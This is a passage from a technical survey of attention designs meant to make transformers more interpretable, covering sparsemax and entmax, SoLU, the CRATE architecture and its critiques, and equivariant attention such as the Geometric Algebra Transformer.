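Sparsemax gives all the attention to one token when its score leads the next highest by at least 1. In the earlier example of "Mary met John", the scaled scores were 3, 1 and 2, so a sparsemax head at "John" would read only from "Mary", whereas softmax gave "Mary" 67%. Entmax with α = 1.5 can produce zeros too, and with these scores it would give "Mary" 83%, "John" 17% and "met" nothing. With either function, changing an excluded token's score doesn't affect the weights as long as the score stays below the cutoff for receiving attention.

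Sparse weights didn't appear to reduce accuracy. Martins and Astudillo reported similar performance to softmax on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), with more compact attention. Peters and colleagues reported consistent gains over dense models in translation and in producing inflected forms of words. Both papers also presented sparsity as an aid to interpretability, on the intuition that if only two tokens have any weight, only those two can matter.

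### A sparse weight on a mixed vector

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap in this argument. Attention usually selects hidden vectors, which already mix information from many words. Suppose a sentiment model reads "not very good" and puts all its attention on the position of "good". If the vector there draws 50% of its content from "good", 40% from "not" and 10% from "very", the prediction depends on all three words, but an auditor who trusted the zero weights on "not" and "very" would think it depended only on "good".

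They tested this on three classification tasks from the 2019 dispute (IMDb, SST, and the hockey and baseball posts from 20 Newsgroups), using a recurrent network and a transformer with two layers and one head per layer. To measure mixing, they used gradients to calculate how evenly the words influenced each hidden vector. The score, a normalised entropy, is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same influence. The invented proportions above would score 0.86. The trained models averaged between 0.46 and 0.93, with or without sparse attention, so a hidden vector could not be treated as representing a single word.

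Next they measured how well attention agreed with gradient-based importance, both for the input words and for the hidden vectors. The table gives the rank correlations under softmax and then under sparsemax.

| Model and dataset | Attention and words | Attention and hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| Recurrent, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
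| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

Sparse attention was usually a much better guide than dense attention to which hidden vectors mattered, but not reliably to which words mattered. Meister and colleagues go further and suggest that sparsity may make attention even less useful for interpretation. When importance is measured with gradients, the transformer results support this, especially on IMDb, but the recurrent network's result on SST was strongly in the opposite direction. When it is measured with leave-one-out, three of the six correlations between attention and word importance rose and three fell, mostly by small amounts.

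Their explanation for why this might happen is also weak. They propose that sparsity pushes a model to spread information over different hidden vectors, which would be a case of displacement. If so, mixing should increase under sparsemax, but their mixing scores were slightly lower in five of the six comparisons. They also state that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser. But the correlations they report between sparsity and spread are negative, which means the opposite under their definition of the sparsity parameter. This may be a sign error, but the claim can't be relied on much.

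Meister and colleagues mention one contrary result, from *The Explanation Game* (2020), in which sparse attention made a different measure of explanation quality more useful. Their central objection, which doesn't depend on any of these correlations, is that a zero weight blocks only the direct route for information, as the mask between "John" and "Mary" does.

This problem is less serious for a transformer than it first appears, because only attention moves information between positions. The attention edges in earlier layers therefore show every route by which a vector could have become mixed. An auditor can follow these edges back layer by layer, which is easier when there are few of them. A recurrent network has no comparable edges to follow. Later work therefore kept the sparse edges but stopped treating a single attention map as a list of important words. *Intrinsically Interpretable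 Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which makes the attention of already trained models sparse, still warns against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses entmax for a different purpose, to help models handle long texts.

### SoLU: competition between neurons

Sparse attention does nothing about superposition in the MLP. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this at Anthropic by changing the activation function. Many transformers use GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. The replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share across the layer:

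SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

A larger input to one neuron now shrinks the outputs of the others. For a layer with four neurons and inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax shares are 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024, so the outputs are about (1.91, 0.024, 1.91, 0.024). The ratio of strong to weak values rises from 4 in the inputs to about 80 in the outputs.

SoLU also penalises features that spread over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of its length, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps only 25%. Training therefore tends to give an important feature its own neuron, though not always.

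### What the raters found

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of language models, one ordinary and one with SoLU, from 1 layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Three of the researchers rated 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly, and they had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

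| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% interpretable | about 60% interpretable |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain was consistent up to 40 layers, or about 12 billion parameters, but mostly disappeared in the largest model. With 60 neurons per model, the difference between 42% and 33% is about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also acknowledge that SoLU may work less well in deep models. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

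The SoLU models also included an extra layer normalisation, so part of the gain might not have come from SoLU. A 16-layer model with the normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

More fundamentally, the raters saw only strong activations. A neuron that fired strongly on one topic and weakly on ten others would still pass. Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat that they had become more pessimistic about this measure, and that it is "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim for neurons with a single meaning. SoLU was designed to make the largest activations stand out, so a test limited to those activations makes its neurons look more interpretable than they are.

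The evidence was stronger for the interpretations of some individual neurons. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the predicted token can be read almost directly from its output weights. One SoLU neuron fired on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its output weights raised the scores of random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words, as expected for a base64 neuron. SoLU also helped Elhage and colleagues interpret the first MLP layer of larger models, where they had made almost no progress before. They found separate neurons there for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They made these findings through open-ended exploration and did not run a matching search in ordinary models.

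### The loophole in the normalisation

SoLU on its own made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. With layer normalisation added straight after SoLU, the model performed like an ordinary one between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed down by less than 1%.

Elhage and colleagues had added the normalisation to keep the activations at a convenient scale. They came to believe that it also undid part of what SoLU was for. Because layer normalisation divides by a vector's spread, a vector that SoLU has made small becomes large again. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the effect on four neurons looks like this:

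| Input | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the second vector is about one seventh as long as the first, but after normalisation both have length 2. A feature spread over two neurons can therefore look negligible in the SoLU outputs and still reach the rest of the model at full strength.

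The algebra makes the point more generally. Softmax divides every neuron's exponential by the same total, and layer normalisation cancels any factor that all neurons share. So

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

and the model computes exactly what it would if each neuron had its own activation function, x · eˣ, with no competition through the softmax total. Large inputs still gain disproportionately, because x · eˣ grows so fast, and this may be why some features continue to line up with neurons. But the competition shows up only in the numbers that the auditor reads, since the rest of the model receives them after normalisation.

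To look for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues compared what neurons responded to before and after the normalisation. One neuron seemed to represent "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after the normalisation than before it. He sorted them informally and without blinding, so this is suggestive evidence from one neuron, though a wider inspection of other neurons gave the same impression.

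This is displacement within a single layer. The readable features have the strong activations, while others probably remain in weak ones that the normalisation amplifies. The recovery in performance fits this account, since the model improved once it could use superposition again, but better-scaled activations could explain some of the recovery. Elhage and colleagues considered SoLU an improvement overall because they understood more features. They also warned that the hidden features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at the SoLU outputs could believe they had seen everything. This is a serious drawback for an auditor who needs to rule out an influence, because low activation in a SoLU neuron is no evidence that the feature is absent.

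The broader idea of designing models for reverse engineering persisted after SoLU, as did the lesson of checking what a later normalisation does to small activations. To interpret MLPs, though, Anthropic's team went back to dense models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explores transcoders, which also leave the original activation function unchanged. Using a transcoder therefore doesn't push the original model to represent features in ways that are harder to detect, although the transcoder may fail to capture some of them.

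## CRATE: an attention layer derived from a stated objective

SoLU's designers changed one formula in an ordinary transformer and then checked whether its neurons had become easier to interpret. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, instead started by writing down what a good representation should look like, then derived a layer whose two halves each take a step towards it. Their architecture, CRATE (for "coding rate transformer"), closely resembles a transformer. They call it "fully mathematically interpretable", which is about as strong a claim as anyone has made for building interpretability into attention.

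CRATE began as an image model that, like an ordinary vision transformer, cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. A language version followed in 2024.

### The objective

The objective is based on the coding rate, which estimates how much information it takes to store a set of tokens to within an error ε. Let Z be a matrix whose N columns are token vectors with d entries each. If the tokens come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the estimate is

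R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d / Nε²) ZᵀZ)

The entries of ZᵀZ are the dot products between tokens, so the rate is low when the tokens are short or point in only a few directions. For two tokens of length 1 in a plane, with ε = 1 and natural logarithms, the rate is 0.69 if they are at right angles and 0.55 if they are identical.

Yu and colleagues contend that tokens should settle into several low-dimensional subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts). Training learns a matrix U_k for each subspace, and U_kᵀZ gives the tokens' coordinates within it. Adding the coding rates inside all K subspaces gives

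Rᶜ(Z; U) = R(U₁ᵀZ) + … + R(U_KᵀZ)

The full objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries in Z and λ sets the penalty for each. The first term rewards tokens for being spread out overall, which stops the network from collapsing them all to one point. The second rewards them for being compact within each subspace. The third is there because rotating the tokens and subspaces together leaves the first two terms unchanged. Without it, the coordinates would be as arbitrary as those of the residual stream in an ordinary transformer.

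### Attention as compression

The first half of each layer is meant to lower Rᶜ by taking a step down its gradient. The exact gradient contains a matrix inverse that is expensive to compute, so Yu and colleagues replace the inverse with the first terms of a series. They then apply a softmax to the dot products, so that each token draws mainly on tokens from its own subspace. One head becomes

U_kᵀZ softmax((U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ))

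This is the usual attention formula with tokens as columns instead of rows, except that U_kᵀZ serves as the queries, keys and values. The layer multiplies each head's result by U_k to return it to the full space, then adds the results of all heads to Z. Yu and colleagues also derive a similar formula as the best way to remove noise from a single token that lies near one of several subspaces.

A CRATE head is simpler to inspect than an ordinary head because its query-key and output-value matrices, which normally differ, both equal U_kU_kᵀ. The head attends to tokens that resemble the current one within its subspace and writes the result back into the same subspace. Sharing one matrix also means that queries and keys can be rewritten without changing the head's output only by rotations and reflections, which preserve the subspace but can change the individual columns of U_k.

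CRATE's structure makes its attention heads less flexible. An induction head matches the current token against a record of which token came before another position. This is awkward for a CRATE head, which can only compare the same kind of information at both positions.

### Sparse coding in place of the MLP

The second half of the layer should raise R(Z) while reducing the number of nonzero entries. Earlier work had struggled to do this directly on large datasets, so Yu and colleagues substitute an easier problem. They look for a new matrix Z′ with few nonzero entries, none of them negative, such that DZ′ is close to Z, where D is a learned dictionary of directions. One step of a standard algorithm for this problem, known as ISTA, gives

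Z′ = ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

where η is the step size and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. If D were the identity matrix, the step would subtract ηλ from every entry and remove whatever became negative. With the default values of 0.1 for both η and λ, it would turn (0.5, 0.005, −0.3) into (0.49, 0, 0).

An ordinary MLP adds its output to the stream, but this step replaces the stream. The final vector is therefore no longer a sum of the components' outputs, and auditors lose the simple decomposition that Elhage and colleagues built their framework on. But nothing can bypass the sparse code, whereas in an ordinary transformer a feature can get past an MLP without activating any of the MLP's neurons.

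### What an auditor gains

The derivation gives each operation a purpose and a number for checking it. An auditor can calculate Rᶜ before and after an attention step, and count the nonzero entries before and after a sparse-coding step. If either number moves the wrong way, the layer isn't doing what its designers intended. Ordinary attention offers no comparable test because it has no stated purpose.

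The equations hold for every CRATE model, but trained layers only tend to lower Rᶜ. The step relies on approximations, and the training loss doesn't include the objective, so training adjusts U_k and D to classify images correctly even if this raises the coding rate.

### Results on images

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of vision transformers (ViT) trained on the same data.

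| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Oxford pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4 | 83.2 | 88.6 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3 | 83.6 | 87.4 |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE was 1.6 points behind on ImageNet, which is respectable for a design its inventors had barely tuned. But CRATE-Large scored slightly below ViT-Tiny, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Bai and Ma cite a later version for images, CRATE-α, which performed comparably to vision transformers after careful engineering.

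Yu and colleagues tested whether the layers worked as intended by averaging Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries over 1,000 images. In most cases, both fell from one layer to the next. The share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, which they attribute to the classifier on top. Trained models did much better than untrained ones, so training seemed to bring the layers closer to their stated purpose.

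This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the CRATE paper measured Rᶜ after each attention step and a sparse-coding step comes between consecutive measurements. The sparse coding could have caused the fall in Rᶜ. Testing the attention step alone requires measuring Rᶜ immediately before and after it, with the same subspaces.

Bai and Ma also cite a finding that CRATE's representations pick out whole objects and their parts after supervised training. A longer paper with the same main title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), claims that CRATE's internal representations are "much more interpretable" than those of black-box transformers. A map that outlines a dog is good evidence that the model has separated the dog from the background, but weaker evidence that the classifier relies on that separation, for the same reasons that attention maps over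 words were weak evidence in 2019.

### Does the attention step compress?

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, ran the missing check. They stacked 12 attention steps with no sparse coding between them, fed in 196 random tokens, and found that Rᶜ rose at every step.

They blame the approximation of the gradient. Rᶜ is a sum of logarithms of numbers that are at least 1, and for a number x close to 1,

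log x ≈ (x − 1) − ½(x − 1)²

The attention step in CRATE uses only the second term. Making −½(x − 1)² smaller pushes x further above 1, which raises the logarithm. In the same set-up, the exact gradient lowered Rᶜ, but the approximation with both terms raised it.

Some of this problem is about length, as a small example shows. In their derivation, Yu and colleagues shrink each token before adding the attention output, but the layer they build leaves out the shrinking. Suppose one head sees two tokens with coordinates (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in its subspace. Its attention outputs for them are (0.84, 0.32) and (0.76, 0.48). With the constants set to 1, the possible updates have these effects:

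| Update | New tokens | Coding rate | Coding rate after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Half the token plus half the attention output | (0.92, 0.16) and (0.68, 0.64) | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Token plus attention output, as in CRATE | (1.84, 0.32) and (1.36, 1.28) | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| Token minus attention output | (0.16, −0.32) and (−0.16, 0.32) | 0.11 | 0.55 |

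The CRATE update gives the tokens exactly the same directions as the version with shrinking, but twice the length. The coding rate rises only because of this extra length, which the layer normalisation before the sparse-coding step cancels. Hu and colleagues are right that the update raises the coding rate when it should lower it, but the update can still draw similar tokens together. Their random tokens are also a poor test of this, because if the entries were standard Gaussian, each token would attend almost entirely to itself and every update would roughly double its length.

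Their accuracy results are harder to explain away. They trained small models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, and varied how the layer handles the attention output.

| Treatment of the attention output | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Multiplied by the U_k matrices and added, as derived | 76.87 |
| Multiplied by a fixed random matrix | 80.73 |
| Multiplied by the U_k matrices and subtracted | 81.52 |
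| Multiplied by the identity matrix | 83.18 |
| Multiplied by the transpose of the U_k matrices | 85.49 |
| Multiplied by a freely trained matrix | 86.67 |

The layer that follows the derivation most literally did worst, even worse than one with a random output matrix. The layer with a freely trained output matrix did best, although that model also had 45% more parameters. Yu and colleagues used this version, including for their ImageNet results, and an appendix to their paper describes the replacement as a change "for the sake of implementation simplicity". In the models they tested, the query-key part of a head is still U_kU_kᵀ, but the head's output is no longer tied to its subspace. An auditor would therefore have to study the output-value part separately, as in any transformer.

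Hu and colleagues also tracked the whole objective in complete models. Before training, it improved through roughly the first 9 of 12 layers and then got worse. Most layers therefore worked as designed, even though their attention steps did not. They conjecture that the ReLU in the sparse-coding step does some of the compressing. As training went on, the objective got worse at almost every layer.

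This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding, but they measured Rᶜ and sparsity separately on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues combined them with R(Z) on smaller datasets. The findings could both be correct if training improves two of the terms and worsens the third. Even so, an auditor couldn't assume that a trained CRATE optimizes the objective as a whole.

The objective seems to track how well models generalize. Across 64 trained models, those that scored better on it tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.41 at the two widths tested. No other measure in the comparison correlated with this gap as well overall. But adding the objective to the training loss raised CRATE's CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 86.67% to 86.79%. Hu and colleagues caution that their study was small and covered only the CRATE family.

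Yu and colleagues described their approximations as the simplest possible choices and expected more careful derivations to produce better layers. A faulty approximation therefore doesn't invalidate the general approach, but it does mean that nobody can infer the existing layer's behaviour from its derivation. The book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents CRATE again and states that each layer "consistently decreases" the compression and sparsity measures. This claim is about whole layers, so it could hold even if the attention step raises Rᶜ, provided the sparse-coding step more than offsets the increase.

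### CRATE as a language model

Bai and Ma adapted CRATE to predict text. They added a causal mask, widened the dictionary D to four times the width of the stream, and ran two steps of sparse coding per layer. They trained models with 1 to 12 layers alongside GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. Because CRATE shares matrices, its 6- and 12-layer versions have about two thirds as many parameters as their GPT-2 counterparts.

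CRATE predicted text less well than GPT-2. With one layer, validation loss was 4.06 for CRATE and 3.83 for GPT-2; with two layers, 3.55 and 3.23; and with three, 3.46 and 3.11. The three-layer gap of 0.35 means that GPT-2 typically gave the correct next token about 1.4 times as much probability as CRATE did. Even the two-layer GPT-2 had a lower loss than the three-layer CRATE. Bai and Ma describe the larger CRATE models as close to GPT-2 but acknowledge that CRATE still trails.

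To measure interpretability, they had one language model write an explanation of each neuron from sample texts. A second model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other samples. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100. They used two scoring methods from OpenAI. One tests on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron, and the other tests on random texts only. A third method, from Anthropic, uses much shorter texts. Each cell gives CRATE's score first and then GPT-2's.

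| Layers | Strong and random texts | Random texts only | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 at every size except the one-layer model, where GPT-2 scored clearly higher on all three measures. Bai and Ma emphasise a 103% improvement, which is the six-layer result on random texts, where the correlation rose from about 0.03 to 0.06. Explanations that predict activations this poorly give an auditor very little to rely on in either model. At 12 layers, two of CRATE's three advantages had nearly disappeared, much as SoLU's did in its largest model.

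The advantage also depends on the model that predicts the activations. When Bai and Ma replaced a 7-billion-parameter predictor with a 70-billion-parameter one, the average lead on strong and random texts fell from 3.4 points to 0.2 for the two-layer models and from 4.6 to 1.6 for the three-layer ones. The six-layer lead fell only from 1.9 to 1.7. Some of CRATE's lead in the two- and three-layer models may therefore come from its neurons being easier for a weak model to predict.

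Bai and Ma considered whether CRATE is easier to explain only because it is a weaker or smaller model. A half-trained CRATE scored lower than a fully trained one, so poor prediction doesn't by itself raise the score. The 12-layer CRATE also outscored the 6-layer GPT-2, which has almost the same number of parameters. Neither check compares CRATE with a GPT-2 model that predicts text equally well.

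CRATE's built-in sparse coding was supposed to make sparse autoencoders unnecessary. Autoencoders take time to train and reconstruct activations imperfectly, whereas an auditor can change a CRATE neuron directly without reconstruction error. But on short texts, GPT-2 with an autoencoder outscored CRATE without one. Adding autoencoders to CRATE raised its score on short texts by about 5.8 points per layer, nearly as much as GPT-2's gain of 6.4. The two architectures then had almost the same average, 16.9 for CRATE and 16.7 for GPT-2, so on this measure the built-in sparse coding did little that an autoencoder couldn't do for an ordinary model.

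CRATE's activations were also denser than GPT-2's, despite the sparsity penalty. Bai and Ma explain that the comparison is uneven, because CRATE's code has to carry everything in the stream while GPT-2's neurons carry only what the MLP adds.

### What the subspaces represent

The objective rewards compact groups of tokens, but it doesn't specify whether a group should consist of gene names, closing brackets or polite refusals. Bai and Ma therefore had to label CRATE's neurons from examples, as they did for GPT-2.

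One neuron in the first layer of the three-layer CRATE fires on biomedical text, and most of its strongest examples contain "overexpression" or "overexpressed". Its automatic label describes the regulation of mRNA and "its role in carbohydrate metabolism", and has a correlation of 0.44, far above the average. The equations identify this neuron as one entry in a sparse code, but only the examples connect it with overexpression. They also suggest that the label is wrong about carbohydrates.

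## Attention built from algebra and symmetry

Yu and colleagues derived CRATE's layers from an objective, but a trained CRATE can depart from that objective, so an auditor still has to measure what each layer does. Symmetry can give a firmer guarantee, because designers can build some symmetries into an attention layer so that they hold for any weights.

They aim for equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in a known way. If a model predicts where the planets of a solar system will be next year, turning the whole system by 90 degrees should turn the prediction by 90 degrees. In symbols, f(gx) = g f(x) for every transformation g in a chosen group, such as all rotations. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change, as with the energy of a molecule when the molecule is rotated.

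### Why no choice of weights can break the symmetry

Suppose each token contains a few vectors in ordinary space, such as a planet's velocity and its position relative to the centre of the system. A head forms its query, key and value as weighted sums of these vectors. It can double the velocity or add it to the position, but it can't treat the x-coordinate differently from the y-coordinate. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I, and apply it to every vector in the input.

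1. Each query q becomes Rq, and likewise for keys and values, because rotating a weighted sum gives the same result as summing the rotated vectors.
2. The scores stay the same: (Rq) · (Rk) = qᵀRᵀRk = q · k.
3. The softmax therefore produces the same attention weights A_ij.
4. The output at position i becomes Σ_j A_ij R v_j = R Σ_j A_ij v_j, which is the old output, rotated.

For example, suppose the tokens (2, 0) and (1, 1) serve as their own queries, keys and values, without the usual division by √d. The first token has scores of 4 and 2, attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and an output of (1.88, 0.12). Rotating both tokens by a quarter turn gives (0, 2) and (−1, 1). The scores are still 4 and 2, and the output is (−0.12, 1.88), which is the original output rotated by the same quarter turn.

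This proof holds for any values of the learned weights, because they enter only as multipliers in the weighted sums. An auditor can therefore verify the property by reading the code, provided the other layers respect the symmetry too. An ordinary ReLU doesn't, because it sets negative coordinates to zero and so depends on where the axes point.

A stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant. This guarantee is stronger than a zero on a single attention edge, which still lets information pass indirectly. If the final answer is invariant, the orientation of the scene can't influence it through any combination of heads and layers. But the proof doesn't show which planets a head attends to, or why.

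### The Geometric Algebra Transformer

In *Geometric Algebra Transformer*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to GATr, a full transformer for three-dimensional data. It is equivariant to translations and reflections as well as rotations. Translations are harder to handle because moving the origin changes the dot product of two positions.

GATr represents its data as multivectors, which are lists of 16 numbers from projective geometric algebra. The algebra has three basis vectors for the directions of space and a fourth, e₀, whose square is zero. Multiplying them in every combination gives 16 basis elements: a plain number, four vectors, six products of two vectors (bivectors), four products of three (trivectors) and one product of all four. Brehmer and colleagues assign objects and movements to these elements as follows.

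| Object or movement | Where the multivector stores it |
|---|---|
| Plane | Vectors: the plane's direction and its distance from the origin |
| Line | Bivectors: the line's direction and its offset |
| Point | Trivectors: three coordinates and a constant 1 |
| Rotation | The plain number and three bivectors |
| Translation | A constant 1 and half the displacement, in the bivectors with e₀ |

An equivariant linear map between two multivectors has nine coefficients, compared with 256 for an unrestricted one. Attention compares queries and keys on the eight entries that don't involve e₀, since the other eight change when the scene moves. GATr also adds a term to the attention score that, for points, is proportional to the negative squared distance between them. An auditor can read this term directly because it gives nearby points higher scores.

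The guarantee showed in tests by Brehmer and colleagues, who trained models to predict the motion of a star and a few planets, then moved the test systems to a different place. GATr and two other equivariant models were as accurate as before, while the ordinary ones failed. In a block-stacking task for a robot arm, GATr trained on 1% of the data matched planners trained on all of it. This leaves open whether the advantage would remain with more computing power.

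Sometimes preprocessing works almost as well as building symmetry into the model. GATr set a new record at predicting the force of blood on artery walls when the arteries pointed in random directions. When the researchers rotated every artery so that the blood flowed the same way, an ordinary transformer was almost as good. They expect this rotation not to help with arteries that branch and turn.

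*Lorentz-Equivariant Geometric Algebra Transformers for High-Energy Physics* (Spinner, Bresó and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of GATr that enforces the symmetry of special relativity. This version matched or beat specialised models.

A symmetry only helps if the problem has it. *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (2026) points out that GATr's symmetry is wrong for traffic, because gravity makes the vertical direction different from the others, and because cars keep to the right, which makes the mirror image of a road scene abnormal. In robotics, GATr's symmetry can be too small. *Screw Attention* (2026) notes that GATr handles a change to the single coordinate frame shared by the whole scene, but each of a robot's links can have its own frame, and GATr would have to learn from data that the choice of those frames doesn't matter.

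When a problem has only part of the symmetry, designers can supply the direction that breaks it as an input. Brehmer and colleagues suggest this for gravity, and *A Lorentz-Equivariant Transformer for All of the LHC* (2024) uses reference vectors in this way. An auditor then has to check the inputs as well as the architecture, because such an input gives the model information that the symmetry would have ruled out.

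None of this shows that a trained GATr is easy to follow. Brehmer and colleagues measured its errors, how much data it needed, and its speed and memory use, but didn't try to explain what a trained model had learned. The slots of a hidden multivector determine how its contents change when the scene moves, but not what they represent. GATr also carries ordinary numbers alongside its multivectors for non-geometric information. The symmetry hardly restricts these numbers, since they don't change when the scene moves, so displacement could happen there. The experiments don't test for it.

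### What an exact symmetry implies about the heads

Equivariance constrains a head's weights surprisingly tightly. In *Inherent Trade-Offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Ông and Bökman (2026) worked out every way a softmax attention layer can be equivariant. Their theorem covers a single layer with at least three tokens, and it requires exact equivariance and transformations that multiply token vectors by length-preserving matrices.

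In the simplest case, every head has a different query-key matrix W_QK and no head has an output-value matrix W_OV of zero. Let P be the matrix by which a transformation acts on both the input and the output vectors. The layer is then equivariant if and only if, for every head and every P in the group, the layer also contains a head with the matrices

P W_QK P⁻¹ and P W_OV P⁻¹

A symmetry can map an attention head to itself or to another head. With two heads and a mirror symmetry, either each head is its own mirror image or the two are mirror images of each other. With a continuous group such as all rotations, each head has to be symmetric on its own. If several heads share a query-key matrix, only the sum of their output-value matrices has to satisfy the symmetry rule.

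This could save auditors work, because the heads fall into families, and someone who understands one head in a family can derive the others by applying the transformation.

Ông and Bökman also found such families in unconstrained layers. They trained a 32-head layer on addition modulo 24, with a penalty for breaking the symmetry, and the query-key matrices formed the regular polygons that the theorem predicts. Without the penalty, a layer learned the task but didn't become equivariant. In a vision model, they used no penalty but made every layer before the last equivariant. Four of the last layer's six heads formed a family, at least approximately, and the other two were symmetric on their own.

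A model can have a tidy structure without having learned the task. In a run modulo 15, one family with the predicted 15-fold pattern contained 26 of the 32 heads. The model answered every training example correctly and every test example wrongly, so an auditor who checked only the pattern would have misjudged it.

### The price of hard-coding a symmetry

Rewriting a head's queries and keys in different coordinates doesn't reduce what the model can compute. Ông and Bökman prove that enforcing a correct symmetry can be harmful, even though it might be expected to exclude only wrong functions.

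Their second theorem applies to finite groups that act the same way on input and output, and to designs whose weights are polynomial functions of freely adjustable parameters. The theorem compares these designs with an unconstrained layer that has the same number and size of heads. The unconstrained layer can usually represent equivariant functions that any single equivariant design cannot. Each head can read only a limited number of dimensions, and each design fixes in advance which symmetric patterns those dimensions will hold. For the eight rotations and reflections of a square, with eight heads and 768-dimensional tokens, it would take at least about 1.6 × 10⁹⁶ designs to cover every equivariant function the unconstrained layer can represent.

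That number counts designs and doesn't measure lost accuracy. A small experiment by Ông and Bökman gives a better idea of the practical effect. They built six equivariant layers with different designs and trained each to imitate the others. With two exceptions, a layer learned nothing useful from a teacher of another design, while an unconstrained layer could imitate all six.

Designers can avoid the loss by using more heads. Averaging a layer over the group keeps every equivariant function and adds no parameters, but for the symmetries of a square it turns eight heads into 64 and takes at least eight times as many operations. In *Euclidean, Projective, Conformal*, de Haan, Cohen and Brehmer (2024) found a more basic version of the problem in GATr. Its projective algebra wasn't expressive enough until they included an operation called the join. Without it, the model can't compute the distance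 between two points.

Both theorems concern one attention layer and exact symmetry. It is still an open question whether similar results hold for a whole transformer or for a model that is only nearly symmetric.

### Proving that a function is impossible

A guarantee that holds for all weights can also show directly that a model cannot compute certain functions. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove such results in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, but only for attention without softmax, where the raw scores are used as attention weights and each output is a cubic polynomial in the input.

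The smallest case shows how this works. Let each token be a single number, let v be the value weight, and let a be the product of the query and key weights. With two tokens, the output at the first position is

(a x₁²) v x₁ + (a x₁x₂) v x₂ = av x₁³ + av x₁x₂²

The two coefficients are equal for any choice of weights, so no such head can compute x₁³ + 2x₁x₂². This equality is an algebraic invariant. If a function violates it, the violation is a certificate that the layer can't produce that function, and no search through weights is needed.

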